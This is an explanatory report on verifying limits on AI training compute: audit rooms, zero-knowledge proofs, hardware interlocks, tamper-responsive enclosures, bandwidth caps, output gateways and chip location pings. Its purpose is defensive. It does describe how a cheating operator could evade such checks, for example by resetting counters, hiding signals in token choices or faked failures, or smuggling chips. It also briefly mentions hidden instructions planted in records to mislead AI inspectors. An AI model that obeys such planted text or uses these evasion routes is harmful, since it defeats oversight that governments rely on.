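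A full challenge also wipes the memory. The Prover would have to reload the weights to continue a hidden training run, and a tap could record that traffic. But the Verifier has to make sure the Prover does not move the weights to a neighboring machine during the test, either by disconnecting the machine or by relying on the timing. Solid-state drives may also have leftover capacity that a wipe cannot reach.

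The chips cannot do normal work while their memory is full of random data. The system overview estimates that filling a pod's main memory takes tens of minutes and filling its drives takes hours. Half an hour would cost a 256-chip pod about $2,000 in lost income, at the $100,000 a day estimated earlier. A half-hour memory test each month would take up only 0.07% of the pod's time, while a six-hour drive test each month would take up 0.8%.

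### A room that neither side controls

In Cankaya's system overview, the secure facility that checks the Prover's records is an isolated auditing environment inside the Prover's data center. The facility could be as small as three server racks and contains at least three computer systems from different supply chains. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third.

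The Verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check through a one-way fiber. The Prover supplies the data they were computed from, and every system receives the same copy. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared work and tests whether it complied with the rules. The result leaves the room only if all the systems agree, and both sides receive it. If nothing is wrong, the result may be just the hashes that passed.

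Fast AI chips are too complex for the two sides to vet fully, so each system consists of a simple, secure computer that hands the heavy work to an ordinary GPU. The simple computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer the Prover claimed, so a GPU with a backdoor cannot just return that answer without doing the work.

If the Prover cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, the Prover has failed the check. A mismatch after re-execution is less clear, since it could come from a false declaration or a technical fault. If the systems disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate. The Verifier could exploit this by rigging its system to disagree, since each blocked result would leak one bit of information to the Verifier. Both sides therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

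CIVET, a precedent from arms control, analyzes radiation measurements from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. But an AI audit involves much more complicated programs, and some rules depend on what a model was used for. Cankaya proposes having AI inspectors read the records to judge that use, though the Prover could try to mislead them with instructions hidden in the text.

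### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the auditing environment. Such a proof is a piece of data that lets anyone confirm that a computation gave a certain result without seeing its private inputs. The Prover could use one to show, without revealing the weights to any of the Verifier's machines, that the declared model produced a reply.

The problem is that the proof takes a long time to produce. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. A chip in the example cluster could run that pass in about 0.13 seconds. Even allowing for the A100 being slower, the proof takes thousands of times as long as the computation.

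Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply, with a separate proof for each token, would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. They consider the technique impractical for everyday use. Cankaya's system overview proposes proving only a random sample of requests, with one proof per request that covers the finished text in one pass. One GPU could then produce about 108 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 2.7% of that day's requests were false. With 100 GPUs, equal in number to 0.1% of the example cluster's chips, that upper limit falls to 0.028%.

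By these numbers, proofs seem to take surprisingly little computing, but the model is small. For one a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take only ten times as long, because zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of model size. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each proof would take 22 hours, and 100 GPUs would produce only about 108 a day. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which does not reproduce a GPU's rounding. Imitating that rounding inside the proof remains an open problem, and without it the Verifier would again have to tolerate small deviations.

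### From the act to the finding

The technical steps could be fairly quick. Hashes can reach the Verifier soon after the traffic passes the tap, the Verifier can challenge them the same day, and re-running a few thousand requests takes hours. If all this took two days, a forbidden run on the full cluster would have reached about 7% of the limit by the time the first false record was found. Power readings could reveal a hidden run on a tenth of the cluster within days if the error were 2%. If the run were smaller than a constant error in the estimate, waiting longer would not reveal it.

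Deciding what a mismatch means could take much longer. Cankaya's system overview notes that a failed check does not reveal whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the Prover can cheat safely if every excuse is accepted. The two sides would need to agree in advance on steps in which the Prover discloses more and more until the cause is clear. If these steps took a month, the full cluster could finish its run in the meantime.

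Late detection can still deter a Prover that would cheat only if it expected not to be caught. Because the hashes would reveal any change to the old records, the Verifier can recheck them years later with better software, and a Prover considering cheating has to guess what that software will be able to detect. Rechecking does not require the original chips, because a program can imitate their rounding, but the Prover must also keep the old weights, software and batch sizes. However, by the time the Verifier discovers a forbidden run, the Prover may have been using the resulting model for years.

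## How external hardware can block as well as observe

Testing samples of recorded work can expose a violation only after the chips have done the work. To stop a run in progress, a device has to withhold something the chips need, such as data, a connection to other chips or permission to continue. A lock inside the chip can do this, and so can external hardware if it sits where the chips' data have to pass.

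*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most detailed proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. The secure enclosure is a casing that prevents the Prover from bypassing the processor, or at least reveals an attempt.

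IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes these parts as additions to the AI chip, but the guarantee processor still counts as off-chip because it can treat the AI chip as a black box. The processor's design can also be open source because it contains none of the AI chip's trade secrets. If the two sides suspect a backdoor, they could install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

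### Checking the work

In the version that Petrie and Aarne most want to develop, software declares each operation when sending it to the AI chip. The guarantee processor logs these declarations and recomputes a small random part of the results to check whether the chip did what the software declared. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match the computing power of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's total.

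Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip would generate 10 kilobytes of logs a second. The example cluster would therefore add a gigabyte every second, too much for each processor to store in full. The processors would have to summarize their logs and check them jointly, perhaps whenever the cluster saves the model's weights. With hourly checks, a forbidden run could complete only another 0.14% of the 10^26 operations before the next check.

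This assumes the processors can recognize a forbidden run, which is as hard here as for on-chip certificates. Petrie and Aarne expect simple properties, such as the number of linked chips, to be fairly easy to check once the log is accurate. Detecting whether a job is training a model comes later in their research plan.

The rules can change, but the guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. This raises the same dispute over control as licensing does. One safeguard is a permanent minimum version of the rules, which slows the chips but which nobody can make stricter. However, the parties could not repair a security flaw in that version without the chip owners' cooperation.

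### Where the interlock sits

A guarantee processor is easiest to fit if it observes from outside the AI chip's data path. For example, it could replace the server's management module, or plug into a spare expansion slot and read the chip's memory. But those readings travel through other components, which a skilled Prover could alter to return false data. A processor in this position also can't block the data the chip actually uses, so it would need some other way to stop the chip.

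Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an interlock, a component on the path that the data have to take. It can refuse to pass them on, and it can encrypt them so that only approved chips can read them. The closer it is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Their estimate for the H100 assumes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. For the links between chips in one machine, this gives:

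900 × 10^9 bytes a second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations a second) ≈ 3% of the chip's computing power

| Position of the interlock | Data rate on an H100 | Cost of encryption | Fits existing servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | 0.5% | Yes, by replacing the network card |
| Links between chips in one machine | 900 gigabytes a second | 3% | Probably only with redesigned boards |
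| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | 11% | No, it needs a new chip package |

The network card looks the most promising. Recent cards handle 800 gigabits a second, contain programmable processors and can already encrypt traffic. Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary in its data centers. But other large operators also have their own network protocols and hardware, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be costly to replace.

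An interlock on the network card cannot inspect traffic between chips in the same machine. This hardly matters for the example rule, because a server with eight chips would need almost 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a rack of 72 would need about 110. If the cards stopped passing data between machines, a run spread across them would halt almost at once, although each chip could keep working with the data it already had. The interlock would be much less useful for enforcing a rule on small models or on how people use finished models.

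### Admitting chips to a cluster

Interlocks can also block a run before it begins, by controlling which chips may work together. Petrie and Aarne's procedure for this, encrypted cluster formation, goes roughly as follows:

1. The Prover declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve its list of recipients, and receives their public keys.
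3. It creates a random key for its own outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to the approved recipients only.
4. The recipients load the key and can then read the data.

A chip outside the group receives only data it cannot decrypt. The authority does not need to know what the job is. It could refuse any group of more than 1,000 chips, for instance, since a group of that size would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. (In another version, the processors look up the public keys in a local table. That avoids the need for an outside connection, but nobody then has to approve each cluster.)

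AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so each chip uses a single key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can read everything its senders transmit with those keys, and could also forge messages from those senders. Network switches that add up results in transit would need their own guarantee processors to read the data. Nvidia's newest racks already encrypt their internal links, but that encryption relies on Nvidia's own chips, so it would not satisfy a Verifier that distrusts those chips.

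### Counting operations across many chips

Limiting the size of groups also stops large jobs that are allowed. A more precise rule lets the whole cluster work together but stops it at 10^26 operations. A chip's own counter cannot distinguish one huge run from many small jobs, so Petrie and Aarne have the interlocks pass their counts along with the data.

Each chip starts with a power cycle, which clears its memory, and its interlock sets a new counter to zero. The interlock keeps a log with an entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, and attaches this log when it sends data. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, where both logs list the same chip, keeps the higher number.

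Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

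In the example cluster, each entry would reach about 10^21 after 29 days. The 100,000 entries would then add up to 10^26, and the interlocks would stop passing data.

At 28 bytes per entry, the log would be 2.8 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider even the 30 megabytes needed for a million chips insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. But many back-end transfers are only a few to tens of megabytes, so attaching the full log to each one would slow the cluster badly. The interlocks could probably send it every few seconds instead. A log a few seconds out of date would omit about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the limit.

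The count is less reliable when data come from outside. A Prover could stop just short of the limit, save the weights, restart the chips and load the weights as if they were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and certify their hash, or that the interlocks could accept data only if someone had registered their hash months before. With a three-month delay, this violation would still be possible, but the example cluster would need about 148 days instead of 58 to reach 2 × 10^26 operations.

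The total can also be too high, because it includes any work that might have influenced the data. If all 100,000 chips exchanged data while serving customers, they would reach the limit in 29 days without training anything. Operators could avoid this by serving customers from small, separate groups of chips. The total can be too low if a chip generates many pieces of training text and passes on only the best one, because the log sent with it may leave out work that other chips did for the discarded attempts.

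### Sealing the hardware

A Prover who can rewire the server could bypass the interlock. If the aim is only to verify what happened, the enclosure has to be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can tell whether someone has opened it. Such inspections are possible today, although Ansari notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Blocking requires more of the enclosure than observing does. A Prover who no longer cares about being caught could break the seals, remove the interlocks and finish the run. To prevent that, the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, meaning it permanently disables the chip before anyone can get past the guarantee processor. How well external hardware can block an open violation therefore depends mostly on the enclosure.

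Tamper-responsive enclosures exist for small security processors. One method is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. At the time of Petrie and Aarne's report, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US standard for such products. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

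Another approach derives a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall. Damage to the wall destroys the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. This requires no battery, but a Prover who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every chip.

Petrie and Aarne suggest physically disabling a chip with charged capacitors that would send a destructive voltage through it, a method that might suit existing hardware. They also describe one-time switches built into the circuits of new chips. The conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported mixed results from trying to destroy data-center GPUs with small explosive charges, and left connecting the charges to tamper sensors for future work.

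AI chips are harder to seal than small security processors because each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings in the casing, which could be filled with metal foam so that nobody can see or reach straight through. A liquid coolant could instead circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Chips also break. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model that one unexpected hardware failure occurs for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. That would mean 48 failures a day in the example cluster. The average time between failures depends on how many chips share an enclosure:

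- one chip: 5.7 years
- a server with eight chips: about eight and a half months
- a rack with 72 chips: 29 days

Some failures would not require opening the casing, but a sealed rack would still need spare chips inside it. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in racks like Nvidia's, where all chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

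Larger enclosures are nevertheless quicker to design because they do not have to fit a particular chip. The largest would be the data center itself. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes combining chip attestation with access controls and tamper-evident cameras whose footage third parties could view. However, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) finds that the tamper-proof cameras used by the International Atomic Energy Agency are not commercially available, and suggests using an ordinary security camera instead. Another limitation is that a guarded building can only reveal that someone has removed an interlock, whereas a tamper-responsive casing would disable the chip.

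### Slow links between groups

External hardware can hinder a large training run without examining any data. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their connection to everything else is just fast enough to serve customers. The chips still compute at full speed, but they cannot efficiently take part in a training run that spans many groups.

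The limit works because serving a model needs so little bandwidth. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and about 200 bytes per token:

128 × 2,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 51 megabytes a second ≈ 0.4 gigabits a second

The same 128 chips normally have about 102,000 gigabits a second of back-end bandwidth, 250,000 times as much.

During training, the groups have to exchange weight updates. Suppose the model takes up a terabyte, each update is the same size, and the full cluster would normally make one update every ten seconds, or 250,000 in 29 days. Sending a terabyte through the limited link takes about 5.4 hours, so the run would take roughly 150 years, compared with 62 years for a single group working alone.

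Better methods of distributed training could undo most of this. If each group trained separately for 500 steps between exchanges, the cluster would need only 500 exchanges, which would take 113 days. If the groups also compressed each update to a quarter of its size, the exchanges would take 28 days, about as long as the computing itself. Together, these two changes would reduce the traffic by a factor of 2,000. The numbers are illustrative, and exchanging compressed updates less often may make the training less effective. Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

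The Verifier could respond with a tighter limit. Most of the 200 bytes per token is formatting, and a token of plain text takes only about four bytes. If a device outside the group added the formatting, the link could be 50 times slower, and the exchanges in the compressed run would take almost four years. But loading a new one-terabyte model into each group would then take 11 days, so the operator would need a supervised way to bypass the limit. Customers who send images or long documents would also need more bandwidth.

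A limit on bandwidth does little against projects that spend most of their computing on generating text. Many groups of chips could generate training text, work that looks just like serving customers, and send the text to one group that trains on it. Groups therefore have to stay small, because if the training took a tenth of the 10^26 operations, a group of 128 chips would need more than six years, but a group of 1,000 would need only 290 days.

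There are two ways to limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. In an on-chip design known as a "fixed set", each chip exchanges data at full speed only with certain others. Interlocks could do much the same by giving decryption keys only to members of the set. The off-chip method uses slower network equipment between groups and ensures that nobody adds a cable. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require physical access and monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the Prover's code. It is probably the easiest blocking method to retrofit, and it works from the start of a run because it doesn't depend on detecting anything first.

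### Holding back results

A gateway at the edge of the building could hold outgoing data until someone had checked it. The Secure Gateway Device already delays packets briefly, but the checks on its records happen later. Holding data for longer would not take much storage. The example cluster sends out at most 40 gigabytes a second, so a full day's output would fit on about 124 hard drives, costing €62,000.

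Checking everything before release would be much harder. Re-running a finished reply takes a fifth to a third of the computation needed to write it, so checking every reply would still take 20,000 to 33,000 chips as fast as those in the cluster, and customers would have to wait for the result. A workable gateway would probably release ordinary replies at once, test a sample of them afterwards, and hold only large files. It could stop an undeclared model from leaving as a file, but the model might still leak out slowly through small changes to the replies.

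Cankaya and colleagues suggest reducing that leak by having the gateway choose each token. The servers would send it about 50 candidates, and the gateway would add a little noise to their scores before choosing. The Prover could then no longer use tiny differences in score to carry a message. The extra round trip would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to produce the token.

A Prover could also signal by pretending that hardware had failed partway through a reply. The point where the reply stops can carry about 13 bits. With 48 such failures a day, the example cluster could send out roughly 620 bits a day, enough for a short sentence, without exceeding the normal failure rate. The gateway could disrupt these signals by adding fake failures of its own.

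None of this stops the computation, and the Prover could still use the new model inside the building. Training that spans several data centers is also a difficulty. A reply in the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* calls it a tricky edge case, because the links between sites carry extreme amounts of data and are hard to secure.

### What exists in late 2026

Progress on FlexHEG has been slower than its supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) aimed for "guaranteeable chips" by the end of 2025. In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne instead called for a system that operators could deploy by 2027. They describe development projects totaling roughly 50 to 90 person-years, as part of an effort costing $10 million to $100 million. The prototype they mention measures a chip's power use in fine detail, so it can observe the chip but not block it.

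The start-up Lucid Computing is working on something closer to an interlock. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to retrofit two servers that each have eight H100s. A new management module will start before the rest of the server, check its firmware and sign readings of its power use. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper will limit the data going in and out. A government-funded research institute will try to defeat the system, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

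One target of the 18-month project is to estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%. That would not be accurate enough for the example cluster, where a constant error of 8% could hide a whole run within a year. Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices in the data path and making sure they are installed correctly. With one network card per chip, the example cluster would need 100,000 cards.

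Amodo Design is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with re-execution, so it can detect a violation but not block one.

Work on enclosures is at an earlier stage. The start-up TamperSec, which Cankaya and colleagues cite for this approach, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h claims that they prevent even nanometer-scale changes to a chip, but he also advertises for an engineer to design and prototype the hardware.

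Demand for tamper-protective casings may come first from AI developers who want to protect their models from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on AI chips that handle sensitive weights, which might include erasing the data when someone tampers with the chip. A developer could buy such casings long before any treaty required them. But these casings would be designed to keep outsiders away from the developer's chips, and a Verifier would also need proof that the developer could not open them.

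## How long it takes to cover the chips already in use

Koopmanschap and Barten count about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Hardly any sit behind a tap or an interlock. To cover them, a Verifier can update their software, attach external devices, or wait for owners to buy new chips with verification features built in. Software updates should be the fastest because they require no manufacturing. The best test of this so far is a function that checks a chip's approximate location.

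### Timing a signed reply

Location checks are a response to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Satellite navigation would not help much, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. Ping-based location verification relies on the private key inside the chip instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in an attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and the signal has to go both ways,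 so each millisecond of waiting allows for at most

200,000 km a second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 100 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A server in Singapore would therefore wait at least 26 milliseconds for a chip in Shenzhen to reply over fiber. If the reply comes after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers. (Radio waves travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light through fiber, so a cautious Verifier would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond. Even then, the chip in Shenzhen would need 17 milliseconds.)

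An owner can delay the chip's reply but cannot speed it up. Adding delay only widens the area in which the chip might be, which AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats as a warning sign in itself. Ordinary delays from cable detours, busy routers and the time the chip needs to sign its reply also widen that area, so landmark servers have to be fairly close to the chips they check. Even in the best conditions, the method can hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometers, according to an analysis reported in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*. That is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but it may not distinguish two data centers in the same region.

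The method is cheap. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only version was feasible in the near future. IAPS expected it to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a higher estimate from IAPS, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over 20.2 million chips, that is 12 to 62 cents per chip a year. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so new servers may not be necessary.

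### Pings and inspections compared

The most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a report of September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software and other ways of locating chips all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. (An owner could stage a video inspection, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out.)

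The CSET team then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The difference in labor alone makes this plausible. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, inspecting every frontier chip annually would take about 20,200 inspectors, whereas a few hundred servers could ping every chip daily. But a ping can only show that something is wrong, and someone then has to visit. Feldgoise therefore recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

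CSET studied smuggling, a case in which the chip's designer and the government doing the checking are in the same country. Under a treaty between rivals, the Prover would have to let its chips answer landmark servers that the Verifier trusts, and the Verifier would have to trust a key that the designer put in the chip. The cost per chip would probably still be low, but the two sides would have to agree on who runs the landmarks.

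### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update for estimating a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The update was to appear first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking for ways to support the two older generations, Hopper and Ampere.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. An owner installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin as supported, but not Ampere, and offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The lack of attestation on Hopper seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chip, since the H100, a Hopper chip, already holds a key that can sign a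 ping.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as in the example cluster and about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

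TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no date for the requirement and did not explain how the company would establish a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing. Nvidia's description of the service in May covers inventory, health and integrity but does not mention signal delays. If the location checks rely on inventory data alone, they would resemble the inventory software that CSET judged not secure enough.

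Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gives a rough idea of how quickly software can be introduced on chips already in use. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that location tracking might take as little as six months to introduce, and Nvidia took about five months to go from presenting its software to releasing it generally. Half a year after release, the software covered half a percent of frontier chips. The engineering went about as fast as its supporters had predicted, but owners had little reason to install the software. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* describes a view of machines that their owners have enrolled, so a smuggler can stay out of it by not enrolling.

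### A law to require location checks

The Chip Security Act would give chipmakers and owners a reason to cover the chips already in use. It would require chipmakers to track where their advanced AI processors are and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet law, but it had a good chance of becoming law because congressional leaders planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticizes this path for inhibiting debate.

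The bill's deadline has lengthened and its requirements have loosened in Congress. The original text set a deadline of 180 days from enactment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the defense bill became law with that deadline around the turn of the year, the requirement could start as late as the end of 2027. The committee's text also does not require pings. The Commerce Department could accept periodic audits of a customer's site instead, and Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware away first.

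For chips already in use, the wording may matter more than the deadline. The passage Rehman quotes applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so on a plain reading it would not apply to a chip that has been running abroad since 2024 and stays where it is.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae reports that Representative Foster, the co-sponsor who also wants chips to need licenses, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Transformer mentions a commercial objection that even if companies could comply, foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei rather than buy chips that report to an American server.

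### What a location check leaves out

A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from outside networks cannot answer a ping. The Verifier learns only that the chip did not respond, which can have an innocent cause. The earlier estimate of 48 unexpected hardware failures a day in the example cluster comes to about 17,500 a year. If one in ten of those failures put a chip permanently out of service, about 1,750 chips would stop responding each year without any cheating, and the owner would have to show the dead chips to an inspector. For a data center isolated from outside networks, the Verifier could put a landmark server inside the building, but that would require the kind of physical access that off-chip methods need.

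A location check cannot disable a diverted chip either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Fleet Intelligence only observes, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off GPUs found in China. The bill also would not require a kill switch, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, where the chips are allowed to be. For the same reason, a location check cannot detect a violation of the example rule. If the example cluster had been legally exported to Singapore, its 100,000 chips would pass every ping during the 29 days of a forbidden run.

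Location is an easy case for a software update. The chip only has to sign a number, and the time its reply takes limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Recording snapshots of weights or issuing workload certificates requires trustworthy system software on every chip, which someone has to write and test against attack. Six months is probably too optimistic for those functions, and getting owners to install them would be the same problem as it is for location.

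### Fitting external devices

With external devices, the Verifier does not need to wait for a vendor to update its firmware. Cankaya's target is to deploy them within weeks or months, using components that existing supply chains can deliver in sufficient numbers. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the hardware they monitor, and ideally below 1%.

For the example cluster's chips, these limits come to $300 million and $30 million. The front-end taps cost about $440,000 and the sampling taps between pods cost about $10 million, both well below the lower limit. To stay within that limit, a device for every server could cost at most $2,400, including its share of enclosure, installation and testing.

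The number of devices varies even more than the cost. The next table scales the earlier designs for the example cluster up to all 20.2 million frontier chips, assuming they are all in similar data centers.

| Device | Example cluster | All frontier chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing processor at the building's edge | 75 | 15,000 |
| Sampling recorder, one per pod | 391 | 79,000 |
| Monitoring device, one per eight-chip server | 12,500 | 2.5 million |
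| Interlock on a network card, one per chip | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Splitter on each port between pods | 200,000 | 40 million |

Splitters are made of fused glass, and factories already produce them in bulk. The millions of server devices and interlocks would be harder to supply, because they contain processors and would need a new design that both sides have vetted. Baker and colleagues list finding suitable network taps and sensors, or designing and manufacturing new ones, among the open problems. They also expect analog sensors to need separate trusted clusters for analyzing the data, and those clusters would have to be built too.

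Each side would also want to take apart some of the finished devices to look for hidden changes. As with hashed records, about 3,000 random checks would probably find a backdoor present in one device in a thousand, however many devices the factory made. But if the checks missed it, the Prover would have 2,500 unmonitored servers out of 2.5 million. If the Prover managed to route them all to the same place, their 20,000 chips could finish the forbidden run in about 145 days.

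Installation looks manageable by comparison. Suppose fitting a device takes two hours per server. The example cluster would need 25,000 hours of work, which 50 technicians could do in about two months of eight-hour days. If they took the servers out of service a few at a time, they would lose the equivalent of two hours of the whole cluster's computing, worth roughly $225,000. All 2.5 million servers worldwide would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 technicians. An agreement between rivals might require three times as many people, because each side would want its own observer present.

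Weeks or months is therefore a reasonable target for the front end, and perhaps for the taps between pods, once someone has designed, built and tested the devices, which nobody has done yet. Lucid's project to retrofit two servers will take 18 months, and Cankaya expects taps on copper cables to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. A Verifier who started today would probably wait longer for a tested design than for technicians to install it. The strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips, so they would spread no faster than a feature inside the chip.

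### Waiting for new chips

New chips can have verification features that no update can add to existing chips, such as Petrie's thousands of security blocks. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. After that, the share of computing power the new chips cover depends on how fast total computing power grows.

Let d be the number of months in which the world's installed AI computing doubles. After t months the total has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). If nobody retires any old chips, these make up a share of 2^(−t/d), and the chips sold since the start make up the rest:

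share of new chips = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

With d = 10, the share after two years is 1 − 2^(−2.4), or 81%. Since d is uncertain, it's worth trying several values.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% |
| 14 months | 45% | 70% | 83% |

These shares count from the first sale of a chip with the new feature. If design takes two to three years, coverage reaches 81% four to five years after the decision to add the feature. The calculation assumes that every chip sold after that first sale has it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* states that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, which would make a rule requiring the feature easier to impose. But China is trying to expand its own production, and Chinese designers would include the feature only if their government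 agreed to it.

Fleet Intelligence's attestation, for example, works only on Blackwell and later generations. If those chips had made up all sales over the past two years, they would now account for 81% of installed computing at d = 10. The real share is lower because customers also bought other chips. Even so, for much of the computing that a software update can reach today, the update works because Nvidia built the necessary hardware into the chips years ago.

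This route looks attractive because installed computing is growing fast, but an agreement to slow AI development could remove that advantage. If a treaty limited chip purchases so that installed computing doubled only every 30 months, new chips would make up 43% of the total after two years instead of 81%.

### The old chips remain

Old chips' share of computing can fall without any of them being retired. If new chips with the feature went on sale tomorrow, the old ones would make up only 19% of computing after two years at d = 10, but all 20.2 million of them could be running. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would still need only 100,000 of them for 29 days.

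The amount of computing not covered grows while the new chips are being designed, because owners keep buying chips without the feature until the new ones are ready. With a two-year wait and d = 10, it would grow more than fivefold, to the equivalent of about 107 million of today's chips, enough for more than 1,000 clusters like the one in the example. After a three-year wait, it would be twelve times what it is today.

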